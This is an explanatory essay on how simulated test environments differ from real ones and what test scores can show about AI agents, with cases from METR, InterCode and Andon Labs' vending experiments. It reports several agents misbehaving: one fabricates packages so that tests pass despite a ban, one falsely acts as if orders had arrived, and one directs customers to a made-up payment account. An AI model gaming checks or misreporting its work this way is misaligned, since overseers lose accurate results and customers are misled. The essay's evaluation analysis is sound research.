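# Differences between simulated and real environments, and what they allow us to conclude about the abilities of AI systems and people

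## What a simulated test is and what can be concluded from one

A simulated test puts a person or an AI system in an artificial setting that imitates a real one, and records what happens. Pilots take these tests in flight simulators. AI developers run them on computers cut off from the internet, or on mock company networks with invented staff and files. Most readers of the results want to draw conclusions about the real setting, and which conclusions they can draw depends on how the imitation differs from it.

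Even a small difference between a simulated and a real environment can decide the outcome of a test. InterCode is a collection of computer-security exercises, at roughly secondary-school level, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. In Task 7, the solver has to follow a link in a text file, download a program and run it. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system failed this task because the testers had disabled internet access, so the download command could not work. Anyone at an ordinary desk could have downloaded the file, and the system solved the task reliably when it had internet access.

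The same researchers then switched on the network for all 79 exercises in their set and installed missing programs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 78% of attempts, up from 68.6%, though it had not become any better at computer security. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the network.

### The terms

The system in Task 7 was an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Transluce, the research organisation behind Docent, describes agents as language models that operate this way and keep a lasting memory of their work. Testers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what it can reach. The usual reasons, given in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), are that an agent with free network access can damage outside systems, if only by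 flooding them with requests, and has more chances to collect the score without doing the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a common compromise, which is to block network access where possible but make exceptions for tasks that need published packages.

The sandbox is one part of the simulated environment, which also includes the task, the materials, any people or stand-ins for people, and the scoring. The real setting is the place, including its people, systems and consequences, that testers want to draw conclusions about. They have to specify the real setting before anyone can call a simulation unrealistic. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, an instructions page for its Codex programming agent, states that the cloud version of Codex works without internet access unless the user turns it on. An offline test therefore imitates that deployment fairly well but is a poor imitation of a programmer's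 own laptop.

Capability is what a person or system can do when it tries and has the means, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A test of one is weak evidence about the other, because an agent may be capable of breaking into a server but never do so unasked. Elicitation is the effort, tools and budget that testers use to bring out a system's best performance.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A "security skill" score that partly depends on whether a download command worked has a construct validity problem. External validity is how well a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A test that accurately measures an agent's offline skill can have a problem with external validity alone if its results poorly predict what the same agent does online.

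Psychologists developed most of this vocabulary. Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century to mean how well a cue predicts the property that a perceiver wants to judge. School grades, for example, have moderate ecological validity as a cue to university grades. Later researchers used the phrase to mean that a study resembles everyday life, or that its results hold there, and in 1998 Kenneth Hammond complained that this usage made Brunswik's term meaningless. "External validity" comes from Donald Campbell, who in 1957 distinguished it from internal validity, the soundness of a conclusion within the study itself. It is the safer term because it refers to whether results generalize, not to whether the study looks realistic. An unrealistic feature is a problem only if changing it would change the result. A mock jury that reads a transcript in a classroom doesn't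 look much like a trial, but its verdicts might still match those of real juries.

### Five parts of an environment

It helps to ask about the parts of an environment separately, because a simulation can be faithful in one and wildly off in another.

The most visible part of a test environment is the set of actions available to the agent: which commands work, which sites it can reach, and how much time and money it may spend. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on the same 89 command-line tasks with and without the kinds of restrictions that companies impose on their own machines. The strictest version had a fixed list of permitted internet domains, a mostly read-only disk and no administrator rights. Every agent did worse under it, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The restricted version was closer to working conditions in a company than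 the permissive one.

A test may also lack documents that a real worker would have, or contain some that no real worker would see. In one task from Cybench, a harder set of security exercises, the agent was supposed to exploit a flaw in a blogging service. Meng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had instead read the answer in a configuration file left visible by accident. After they removed the leak, the model failed all ten tries.

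Real systems change, slow down and refuse requests. One InterCode exercise is to find who owns an internet address, but the owner has changed since someone wrote the answer key, so an agent that correctly looks up the owner now fails the task. Real websites also block visitors that behave like automated programs, but a copy of the website on a test server will not do this unless somebody builds it in.

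In a simulated test, other people and agents may be missing or present only as scripts. A mock company network often has no administrator watching it. A mock customer may instead be another language model, which is less likely than a real caller to end the conversation early.

The last part is the scoring and the stakes. One of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks was to build a piece of database software. Under the strict rules, all 36 attempts failed the original check, which looked for the program only where a user with administrator rights would have put it. When the researchers extended the check to the agent's own work folder, 80.6% of the attempts passed. Scoring can also be too generous. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of a set of software issues by automated scoring, plus or minus 19 points. METR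 also looked for faults that would stop a project from accepting the code, such as missing documentation or too few tests, and concluded that automated scoring overestimates capability. The stakes matter because a mistake in a simulation usually has no real consequences, and people, at least, may behave differently when it does.

### Can, cannot, and how often

A reader may use a test result to conclude that an agent can do something, that it cannot, or that it does it a certain share of the time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores reflect incidental features of the test environment as well as the ability being tested, so they can overstate or understate that ability. Which of these features matter depends on which conclusion the reader wants to draw.

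One genuine success in a simulated test is enough to show that an agent can do a task, provided that the same actions would have succeeded outside the simulation. This holds even if the agent failed ninety-nine times before. If the question is whether a system can break into a hospital network at all, those failures offer little reassurance.

It is much harder to show that a system cannot do a task than to show that it can, because any number of failures may have come from the set-up. Guidance from METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix unrelated to ability: a file is missing, the sandbox is stricter than intended, or the model refuses on ethical grounds but would comply after a little extra training. A real failure, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Before reporting a score, METR advises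 repairing spurious failures and rerunning the task, or else counting those attempts as successes. It warns that it based these categories on experience and has not confirmed them by experiment. Even after these repairs, it is hard to set an upper limit on a system's ability, because someone else may find a better prompt or tool.

A more basic check, which testers can easily skip, is whether the task is possible in the test at all. Davidovich and colleagues looked for at least one solution to each of their 89 tasks under the strictest rules. For 50 tasks the benchmark's own solution still worked, and for another 32 they wrote a new one. The remaining seven were impossible, one of them purely because the rules blocked the site that held a necessary file. Any agent would score zero on those seven under these rules, so those scores don't measure an agent's ability.

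"Does it this often" requires different evidence again. The tasks and conditions have to resemble the real ones, and there have to be enough attempts to average over. If the agent can choose whether to act, the rate depends on its propensity as well as its capability. A single success in favourable conditions, as Kapoor and colleagues note, may be evidence that a task is feasible but tell us very little about a typical attempt. The choice of tasks can also unintentionally change the question. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version of the exercises above, leaves out 22 of the original 100 because they need internet access. This is sensible for an offline test, but the score then measures the success rate only on exercises that don't need a connection.

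### When a score is a lower or an upper bound

A simulation that is wrong can still be informative if we know the direction of its errors. A strategy here is a complete course of action, from the first command to the final answer. We can compare the best result any strategy can reach in the simulation with the best any can reach in reality.

If a simulation differs from reality only in lacking some options, every strategy available to the agent in the test is also available in reality and works just as well there. The best result possible in the simulation is therefore a lower bound on the best result possible in reality, where the additional options might allow something better. A test that differs from reality only in being offline is an example, since anyone with a working connection can choose not to use it.

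If a simulation differs from reality only by removing obstacles, such as defenders or limits on how often a server responds, then every strategy that works in reality also works in the simulation, as do some that would fail in reality. The best simulated result is therefore an upper bound on the best real result.

Many simulations leave out both things that would help and things that would hinder. An offline mock network with no administrator, for example, lacks the web, which could help an attacker, and a defender, who could stop one. The best result on it may be better or worse than the best result possible on a real network, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. We can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

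The argument holds only if a pass in the test is also a pass in reality. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small software projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. In one series of 16 runs with no rule against fabrication, the agent fabricated a substitute for the package every time, and the tests passed. When its instructions explicitly banned this, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. The systems that ran the agents mostly recorded such runs as successes. In principle, success despite a missing option should carry over to reality, but treating these passes as a lower bound on ability would credit the agent with installations that never took place.

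A second caution is that the bounds apply to the best achievable result, while a test measures what one agent achieved. If the simulation differs only in lacking some real options, a success still shows that the task can be done in reality, because the agent's result is no better than the best simulated result, which is no better than the best real one. If the simulation is easier than reality, an agent's poor score may be far below the best achievable there, so it sets no upper limit on real performance unless the elicitation was good enough to bring the two close together. This is much of why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can".

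A particular agent won't necessarily do better with more options, because it has to choose among them and may choose badly. METR's list of common failures includes agents that overuse one tool and agents that look up things the model already knows. An agent with a browser could use its whole budget reading and finish less than it did offline. Total scores do usually rise with more options, and all twelve agents in *Permission Denied* scored higher with the restrictions off. But on the 82 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues had shown to be solvable under the strict rules, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1% when the restrictions were lifted.

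### Ten tasks, and why totals mislead

A simulation can overstate an agent's ability on some tasks and understate it on others. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks in an offline simulation and solves four. In reality it would fail two of those four, because an administrator would notice it and step in. It failed three of the other six only because they required a download, and it would solve those with a connection. It would fail the last three in either environment. In reality it would therefore solve 4 − 2 + 3 = 5 tasks.

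| | Solved in reality | Failed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved offline | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Failed offline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The agent solves four tasks in the simulation and five in reality, so the simulation's total is close, though slightly low. But the simulated result for a task doesn't help predict whether the agent will solve that task in reality. In reality, the agent solves two of the four tasks that it solved in the simulation and three of the six that it failed there, which is half in each case.

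The simulated and real totals are close because two errors of nearly the same size cancel, which depends on this particular mix of tasks. On ten tasks that all need a download and involve no administrator, the same agent might score zero in the offline simulation and ten in the real environment. Correcting only one error can also make the simulated total less accurate. Connecting the simulation to the internet surely makes it more realistic, but it raises the total from four to seven, which is further from the true total of five. Adding the administrator without the internet connection lowers the total to two, and it takes both changes to reach five.

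A close match between simulated and real totals is some evidence of how often this agent succeeds on this mix of tasks, but almost none of how it will do on any single task, or of how another agent will do, since that agent's errors may not cancel out. To validate a simulation against reality, testers need to compare the results task by task and find out why the agent succeeded at some tasks in one setting but failed at them in the other.

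## The views that simulated tests understate ability and that they overstate it

Researchers disagree about whether simulated tests usually understate or overstate ability. Some think the scores are too low because agents in a test lack tools, money or help that they would have in reality. Others think the scores are too high because a test leaves out much of what makes the real task hard, and developers can train their systems to pass it.

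### Why a failed test can understate ability

A genuine success shows that a task is possible, but a failure may have nothing to do with the skill being tested. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of an agent stopped by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on how many requests it may send, or a badly built menu. An agent that can book a flight might still score zero because the airline's website blocks automated visitors.

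Someone running a single test can clear such an obstacle by hand and let the agent continue, but nobody has time to do this across hundreds of benchmark tasks. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Three hundred tasks at that price would cost $6 million, so benchmark designers choose smaller tasks and tighter budgets, and we learn little from their results about what an agent could do with a large budget.

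Kapoor and colleagues care about the best case because they want early warning. What an agent can do today only with a lot of money and some human help may soon be common, and governments and companies need time to prepare. An average over many cheap attempts is the wrong statistic for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues call best-case performance the "upper bound", which can be confusing, because a demonstrated best case is a lower bound on what the agent can do. A better prompt or a larger budget might improve the result.

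### Can anyone show that an agent cannot do a task?

An obvious objection is that this reasoning makes it impossible to show that a system lacks an ability. Even after a thousand failures, someone could say that a different prompt would have worked. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether a system is safe to release, because they would most like to establish that it can't do some dangerous thing.

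I think the objection succeeds against an unqualified claim that an agent "cannot" solve a task, but testers can make the narrower claim that the agent does not solve it with stated resources. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this by recommending that testers report success per dollar of budget, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester claims that an agent with a browser, $100 and 50 attempts doesn't solve a task, anyone can refute the claim by showing that the agent solves it within those limits.

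A claim about what an agent can do has to include the number of attempts. Suppose an agent fails 50 times out of 50. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)^50, which is about 5% when p is 5.8%. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can rule out success rates above about 5.8% but not rates below it. The 50 failures are therefore compatible with near-certain success for someone who makes twice as many attempts, because at a rate of 5.8% the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.058)^100, or about 99.7%.

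This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. The attempts are not independent if an early one alerts somebody who then blocks the rest. Assuming that the user can recognise a success is reasonable for breaking into a server, but much less so for a scientific result that might be wrong.

A claim about what a system can do with stated resources also goes out of date. If computing becomes cheaper, a result for a $100 budget describes a smaller share of the people who might use the system. Testers therefore have to choose resources similar to those of the users they are worried about, and repeat the test when those users' resources change.

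### Why a passed test can overstate ability

Simulated tests can also overstate ability, and engineers knew this long before they had AI agents to test. The control engineer John Doyle described the problem with David Alderson in 2010, and the safety researcher David Woods later named it "Doyle's catch". In the wording Woods published in 2016, modern simulation and prototyping tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Real conditions are rarely ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration still needs to be robust enough to work elsewhere.

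A simulated test can overstate ability even when nobody cheats. The people who build a simulation leave out things that are slow, expensive or hard to program, and these may be what makes the real task difficult. A success under idealised conditions is therefore weaker evidence of ability, because the same actions might have failed outside the simulation.

The other main argument for overstatement is that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks repeatedly and an automatic check rewards the successes. A benchmark already supplies the tasks and the check, and some platforms for running benchmarks are also used for training. Keeping the test questions secret helps only partly, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. Kapoor and colleagues also mention models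 that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions, which raises the score but is undesirable in a system that advises doctors.

Neither argument tells us how large the overstatement is. METR has tried to measure it for software in two ways.

METR's 2025 work on time horizons measures AI agents by how long their tasks take skilled people. The researchers also scored tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as mistakes that the agent can't undo or surroundings that change while it works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that tidy benchmarks overstate the level of ability more than its growth.

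### What maintainers thought of code that passed its tests

METR's other study concerns the scoring of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from twelve open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent writes a change to the code, and an automatic grader runs tests to check that the change resolves the issue. On a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code would also have to accept the change.

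METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes that AI systems had written for 95 of the issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. Since maintainers can disagree, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%. A system with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

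Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their work than when the automatic grader did. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't resolve the issue.

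METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would raise the 68% and so lower the agents' adjusted scores. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code.

A more important limit is that each agent submitted its work once, without feedback, whereas human developers usually revise theirs after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. It concludes that someone who reads a benchmark score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" may overestimate how useful the agents are without more elicitation or human feedback.

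The result agrees with METR's smaller review from 2025, in which its own staff judged one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines of code, compared with about 17 in the new study. The evidence that agents improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the grader's is weaker. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

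### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Software tests change only the grader. The closest paired comparison that also changes the customers is a vending-machine business that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran first in simulation and then in an office.

In the simulation described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep its vending machine running. It looked for suppliers on the web, ordered stock by email and set prices, and it delegated physical jobs such as restocking to a second agent. A run lasted 2,000 messages unless the agent went bankrupt first. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock.

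Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human each started with $500. Claude finished with $2,217.93 on average over five runs, a gain of about $1,718, and the human finished with $844.05, a gain of about $344. The human result comes from one person who was new to the task and completed 67 simulated days in five hours. Claude kept selling until day 102 on average, so it had more time to earn, but it also sold faster, at roughly 15 items a day compared with the person's five.

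Claude was much less reliable than its average suggests. It increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and the worst run ended at $476. In the shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, and it failed to stock the machine. It then announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when it kept being charged the $2 fee.

This simulation used a formula to model customers. For each product, the language model GPT-4o estimated a reference price, a normal level of sales, and how sharply sales would fall if the price rose. The program then adjusted sales for the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. GPT-4o also wrote the suppliers' emails. Simulated customers could buy a drink or not, but they could not ask for a discount.

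In 2025, Andon Labs put a small fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office and let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. Andon Labs's founders said in *Reality*, from the podcast Latent Space, that they had used almost the same code as in the simulation and replaced the simulated parts. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend* that it would not hire the agent if it were going into the vending business.

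Many of the agent's mistakes involved things that simulated customers couldn't do. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it gave some goods away. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought many of these cubes to sell at a loss. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. When an employee questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. In a simulation where customers can't make requests, an agent's inability to refuse them doesn't hurt its results.

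Haggling doesn't explain all of the agent's failures. The agent raised a price in response to high demand only once, and it kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one for free. These were failures at setting prices, which the simulation had also tested, though in a simpler form.

### How much the comparison shows

The model changed along with the environment, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulation to 3.7 in the real shop. The newer model was not necessarily better at running a business. Petersson, one of the paper's two authors, reports in a talk, *Vending-Bench* (2026), that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in the simulation than the older Opus 4.7. No person ran the office shop under the same conditions, so we also don't know whether a human would have made a profit there.

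Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five simulated runs, so a loss at one real shop would be unsurprising even if the simulation were perfect. The kinds of mistakes an agent makes are better evidence of a gap between simulation and reality than its final balance. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer simulated vending business, similarly argues that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed.

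Anthropic admits that the employees in its office were not typical snack customers and that they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The same agent might have done better with customers who only wanted to buy something. Parts of the test were also still simulated, since Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

The second phase of the project gives some support to the view that simulated tests understate ability. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company and Andon Labs moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it a web browser, customer-tracking software, and a display of what each item had cost. They also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.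 Some of the first shop's failures therefore probably came from missing tools and poor instructions. It is hard to say how many, because the models also changed and the employees were getting tired of asking for deals.

The agent was still fairly easy to fool after it got better tools. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Anthropic had also added a supervising agent to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

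### Newer simulations and harder businesses

Andon Labs has since changed both sides of the comparison. The simulation's second version runs for a simulated year and draws on experience with real deployments to add problems such as dishonest or hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version where agents run competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The rules differ too much from those of 2025 to compare this figure directly with $2,217.

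The real vending machines improved as well. Petersson says they became workable about six months after a difficult start, and Andon Labs eventually found them too easy. It moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and both have mostly done badly.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest balance in Petersson's simulation results, and it was one of three Claude models that ran the San Francisco shop between March and June 2026. The shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. Much of that was rent, which Petersson does not blame on the models. But the shop took in only $17,194 from 512 sales, and running the models cost $15,744, or 92% of revenue, before stock and staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as a boutique with "mediocre home decor". A boutique with a lease is a much harder business than a vending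 machine, so we can't use these figures to judge how wrong the vending simulation is. They do show that leading in one simulated business doesn't guarantee a model even a modest profit in a different kind of real business.

While running a café in Stockholm, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000. Some of its errors were familiar, such as telling a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to get the barista to apply it. Others came from not understanding the café's physical premises. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs when the café had no stove. The agent also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Results improved somewhat after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over, but Petersson warns against comparing the two models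 directly because Gemini had to handle unusual demand after the opening publicity.

Even these businesses keep some of the protections of a test. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent can't cost them their wages.

### Why both views can be right about the same test

The two views are mostly about different parts of the environment. People who think that simulated tests understate ability usually point to the agent's resources, such as its tools, its budget and help when a website blocks it. People who think that the tests overstate ability point to the difficulties the agent faces, such as customers who haggle, tomatoes that spoil and maintainers who reject ugly code. A single test can easily provide too few resources and also make the difficulties too mild.

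METR's audit found a test like this. The automatic grader accepted code that maintainers would have rejected, so the scores were too high as a measure of acceptable work. The agents also could not respond to comments, which may have made them look less able than they were. These problems need separate fixes, a stricter grader for the first and a chance to revise the code for the second. Similarly, the browser and the cost display helped the office shop, but adding them to the original simulation would still have left it without customers who haggle.

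The argument about training is an exception because it concerns what happened to the agent before the test. A test in a perfect copy of one shop could still overstate how well an agent runs shops in general if the agent's developer had trained it on that copy. Testers would need to use shops that the agent had not seen before, because more realism would not solve this problem.

The views do conflict over whether a particular score is too high or too low overall, and settling this requires measurements from the real setting.

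## The view that a simulation can be trusted once its error is measured

Engineers and roboticists usually assume that every simulation has some error, so they ask how large it is and whether it is small enough for the question they want to answer. A flight simulator that shows the wrong crops in the fields below is still good for practising an engine restart, but poor for practising how to choose a field to land in.

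*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) gives two reasons why a simulation's error never disappears. A simulation can include only some features of the world, and it will model even those inaccurately. Inaccuracy is the easier problem, because engineers can often calculate or measure how much it could change a result. Nearly all their methods have trouble with features that are missing altogether.

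### How small errors build up

Most tasks for agents take many steps, and an error at one step can affect all the steps after it. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a limit on the total effect of such errors. They describe an environment as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with certain probabilities and may give a reward. Their result, which researchers call the simulation lemma, compares one fixed strategy in two such environments. If the probabilities and rewards are close enough, the strategy receives nearly the same total reward on average in both.

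In the original proof of the simulation lemma, how close the simulated and real environments must be depends on the number of states, which is enormous for an agent using a computer. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an argument that avoids this dependence. It measures the difference between the two environments at a single step by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If a server answers 97% of requests in the simulation and 95% in reality, and leaves the rest unanswered, the total variation at that step is 0.02.

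Suppose that the total variation is never more than e at any step, and imagine pairing each simulated run with a real one. Because the outcomes of the first step overlap by at least 1 − e, we can choose the pairs so that at least that share of them have the same first outcome. In those pairs the agent is now in the same state in both runs and chooses in the same way, so the next outcomes can match at least 1 − e of the time too. After H steps, at least (1 − e)^H of the pairs still match throughout. A matching pair succeeds in both environments or fails in both, so the success rates can differ by no more than the share of pairs that don't match:

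|simulated success rate − real success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

Over 32 steps, this limit is about 0.28 when e is 0.01 and about 0.81 when e is 0.05. An error of one percentage point per step can grow to 28 points. Adding up the errors instead would give 0.32 and 1.6, and the second figure is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr point out that earlier proofs were loose for this reason.

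This limit is the tightest possible without further assumptions about the environment. Suppose an agent must keep a connection open for 32 steps. The simulated connection never drops, but the real one has a 1% chance of dropping for good at each step. The agent always succeeds in the simulation but succeeds only 72.5% of the time in reality, which is the largest difference the limit allows. Most errors have a smaller effect, because some cancel out and an agent can recover from others.

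The lemma is more useful for understanding how errors grow than for certifying a particular test. It guarantees that a 32-step result is within five points of reality only if e is at most about 0.0016. For a 2,000-step run, the length of one in the vending-machine simulation, e can be at most about one in 39,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the realism of a supplier's emails that precisely. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better mathematics won't shrink the gap, so further progress has to come from training better simulators.

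The proof also assumes that the same run gets the same score in both settings. This assumption did not hold for the code that passed SWE-bench's automatic grader but that maintainers would have rejected.

Testers often use a simulation to choose among several strategies, and the lemma helps there too. If every strategy's simulated success rate is within five points of its real one, the strategy that scores best in the simulation can be at most ten points worse in reality than the best strategy. The gap can be that large because the chosen strategy's simulated score may be five points too high and the best strategy's five points too low.

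### What a missing transition does to the bound

In the lemma, e is the largest error at any step, so a single bad step can make the limit uninformative. Suppose a simulation is perfect except that one server is unreachable, so requests to it always fail when in reality they would always succeed. The total variation at that step is 1, and the limit is 1 − 0^H, or 1. This means only that the two success rates differ by no more than 100 percentage points, which is true of any two success rates.

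The gap can be that large. The agent reliably solved the InterCode exercise that required a download, but couldn't solve it when the connection was blocked.

The effect of the missing server depends on how often the agent tries to use it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that come up when the strategy runs in the simulation. If the simulation is otherwise exact and the agent tries to contact the server in 3% of runs, the other 97% are the same in both environments, so the success rates differ by at most three points. Testers can use the simulation alone to count the runs in which the agent tries to contact the server, because the two environments are identical until the first request. This check takes little work and would have immediately shown that the download exercise was invalid.

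Kearns and Singh found a way to put a lower bound on a strategy's reward even when part of the environment is missing. They replaced every state their algorithm did not yet know well with a dead end, which gives no reward and which the agent can't leave. Since rewards are never negative, any strategy collects at least as much reward in the full environment as in this reduced one. A tester can do the same by ending the run, and counting it as a failure, whenever the agent contacts a server that the simulation lacks. If the rest of the simulation is accurate, the agent's success rate in these tests is a lower bound on its success rate in reality.

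This conclusion is stronger than the lower bound on the best achievable result, but it holds only if the run ends at the error message. An agent that continues may find an offline solution it would have missed with a working connection.

### Correcting for the wrong mix of tasks

A simulation may represent each kind of task accurately but in the wrong proportions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out the assumptions under which a result can carry over to a setting with a different mix. They complain that most writing on external validity lists "threats" to it instead, because this looks more prudent than stating assumptions, which invites criticism.

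Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. People in New York are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result would be misleading there. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and average these results using New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

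P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. The outcome is y, the age group is z, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned treatment x instead of letting patients choose it. In a test of an AI system, x is the agent, y is success and z is the kind of task.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tidy tasks and 40% of messy ones. On a test in which 80% of the tasks are tidy, its overall success rate would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If only 30% of real tasks are tidy, the same agent, with the same success rate on each kind of task, would succeed on 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of them.

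The corrected figure is less certain than the original because it relies heavily on tasks that were rare in the test. With 100 test tasks, the 40% comes from 20 messy ones. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the original 80% and about 15 for the corrected 55%.

The formula assumes that the agent's success rate on each kind of task is the same in the test as in reality. Whether this is plausible depends on how the testers define the kinds. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, researchers have no data on age and use language skill as a stand-in for it. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the cities will differ in language skill but not in the effect of the treatment. Reweighting by language skill would then make a correct estimate wrong.

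Testers could make the same mistake by counting any task with written instructions as tidy. Suppose the easy tasks in the test have instructions and the hard ones don't, but the instructions make no difference to the agent. If a company had the same mix of easy and hard tasks but wrote instructions for only 30% of them, the agent would still succeed 80% of the time there, while the formula would predict 55%.

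The formula also needs a change when the agent itself affects which conditions it meets. An agent that annoys customers will deal with more angry ones, so the right weight is the share of angry customers that this agent would produce, which may be very different from the share that the current staff see. (Whether simulated customers get angry in the way that real ones do is a separate problem.)

Reweighting can't help with a condition that never occurs in the test. Suppose that 30% of real tasks are tidy, 50% are messy, and an administrator interrupts the agent in the other 20%. If the test has no administrator, its results are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100% on those interrupted tasks, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 47% and 67%. This range is 20 percentage points wide because the test leaves out 20% of real tasks, and running more of the same tests will not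 narrow it.

### Minimal simulations and domain randomisation

Another approach is to train or select agents that don't depend on the parts of a simulation that are wrong. Jakobi developed a version of this in the 1990s at the University of Sussex, where he used artificial evolution to design robot control programs. In artificial evolution, a computer generates many programs, tests them all, and breeds the next generation from the best. Testing on real robots was slow. In one experiment by other researchers, 100 generations took 65 hours. The usual alternative was to build the most accurate simulation possible, check it against the robot, and add the right amount of noise.

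Jakobi observed that a simulation has to be accurate only about the features that the control program uses. He recommended choosing a small set of features sufficient for the task and modelling those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulation should vary randomly between trials. A program that depends on these random features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution will favour programs that don't use them. The chosen features should also vary a little, by roughly as much as the builder thinks the model might be wrong.

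The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues added more sensor noise than the real robot had, but the extra noise was present in every trial. Some programs evolved to exploit it and failed badly on the real robot.

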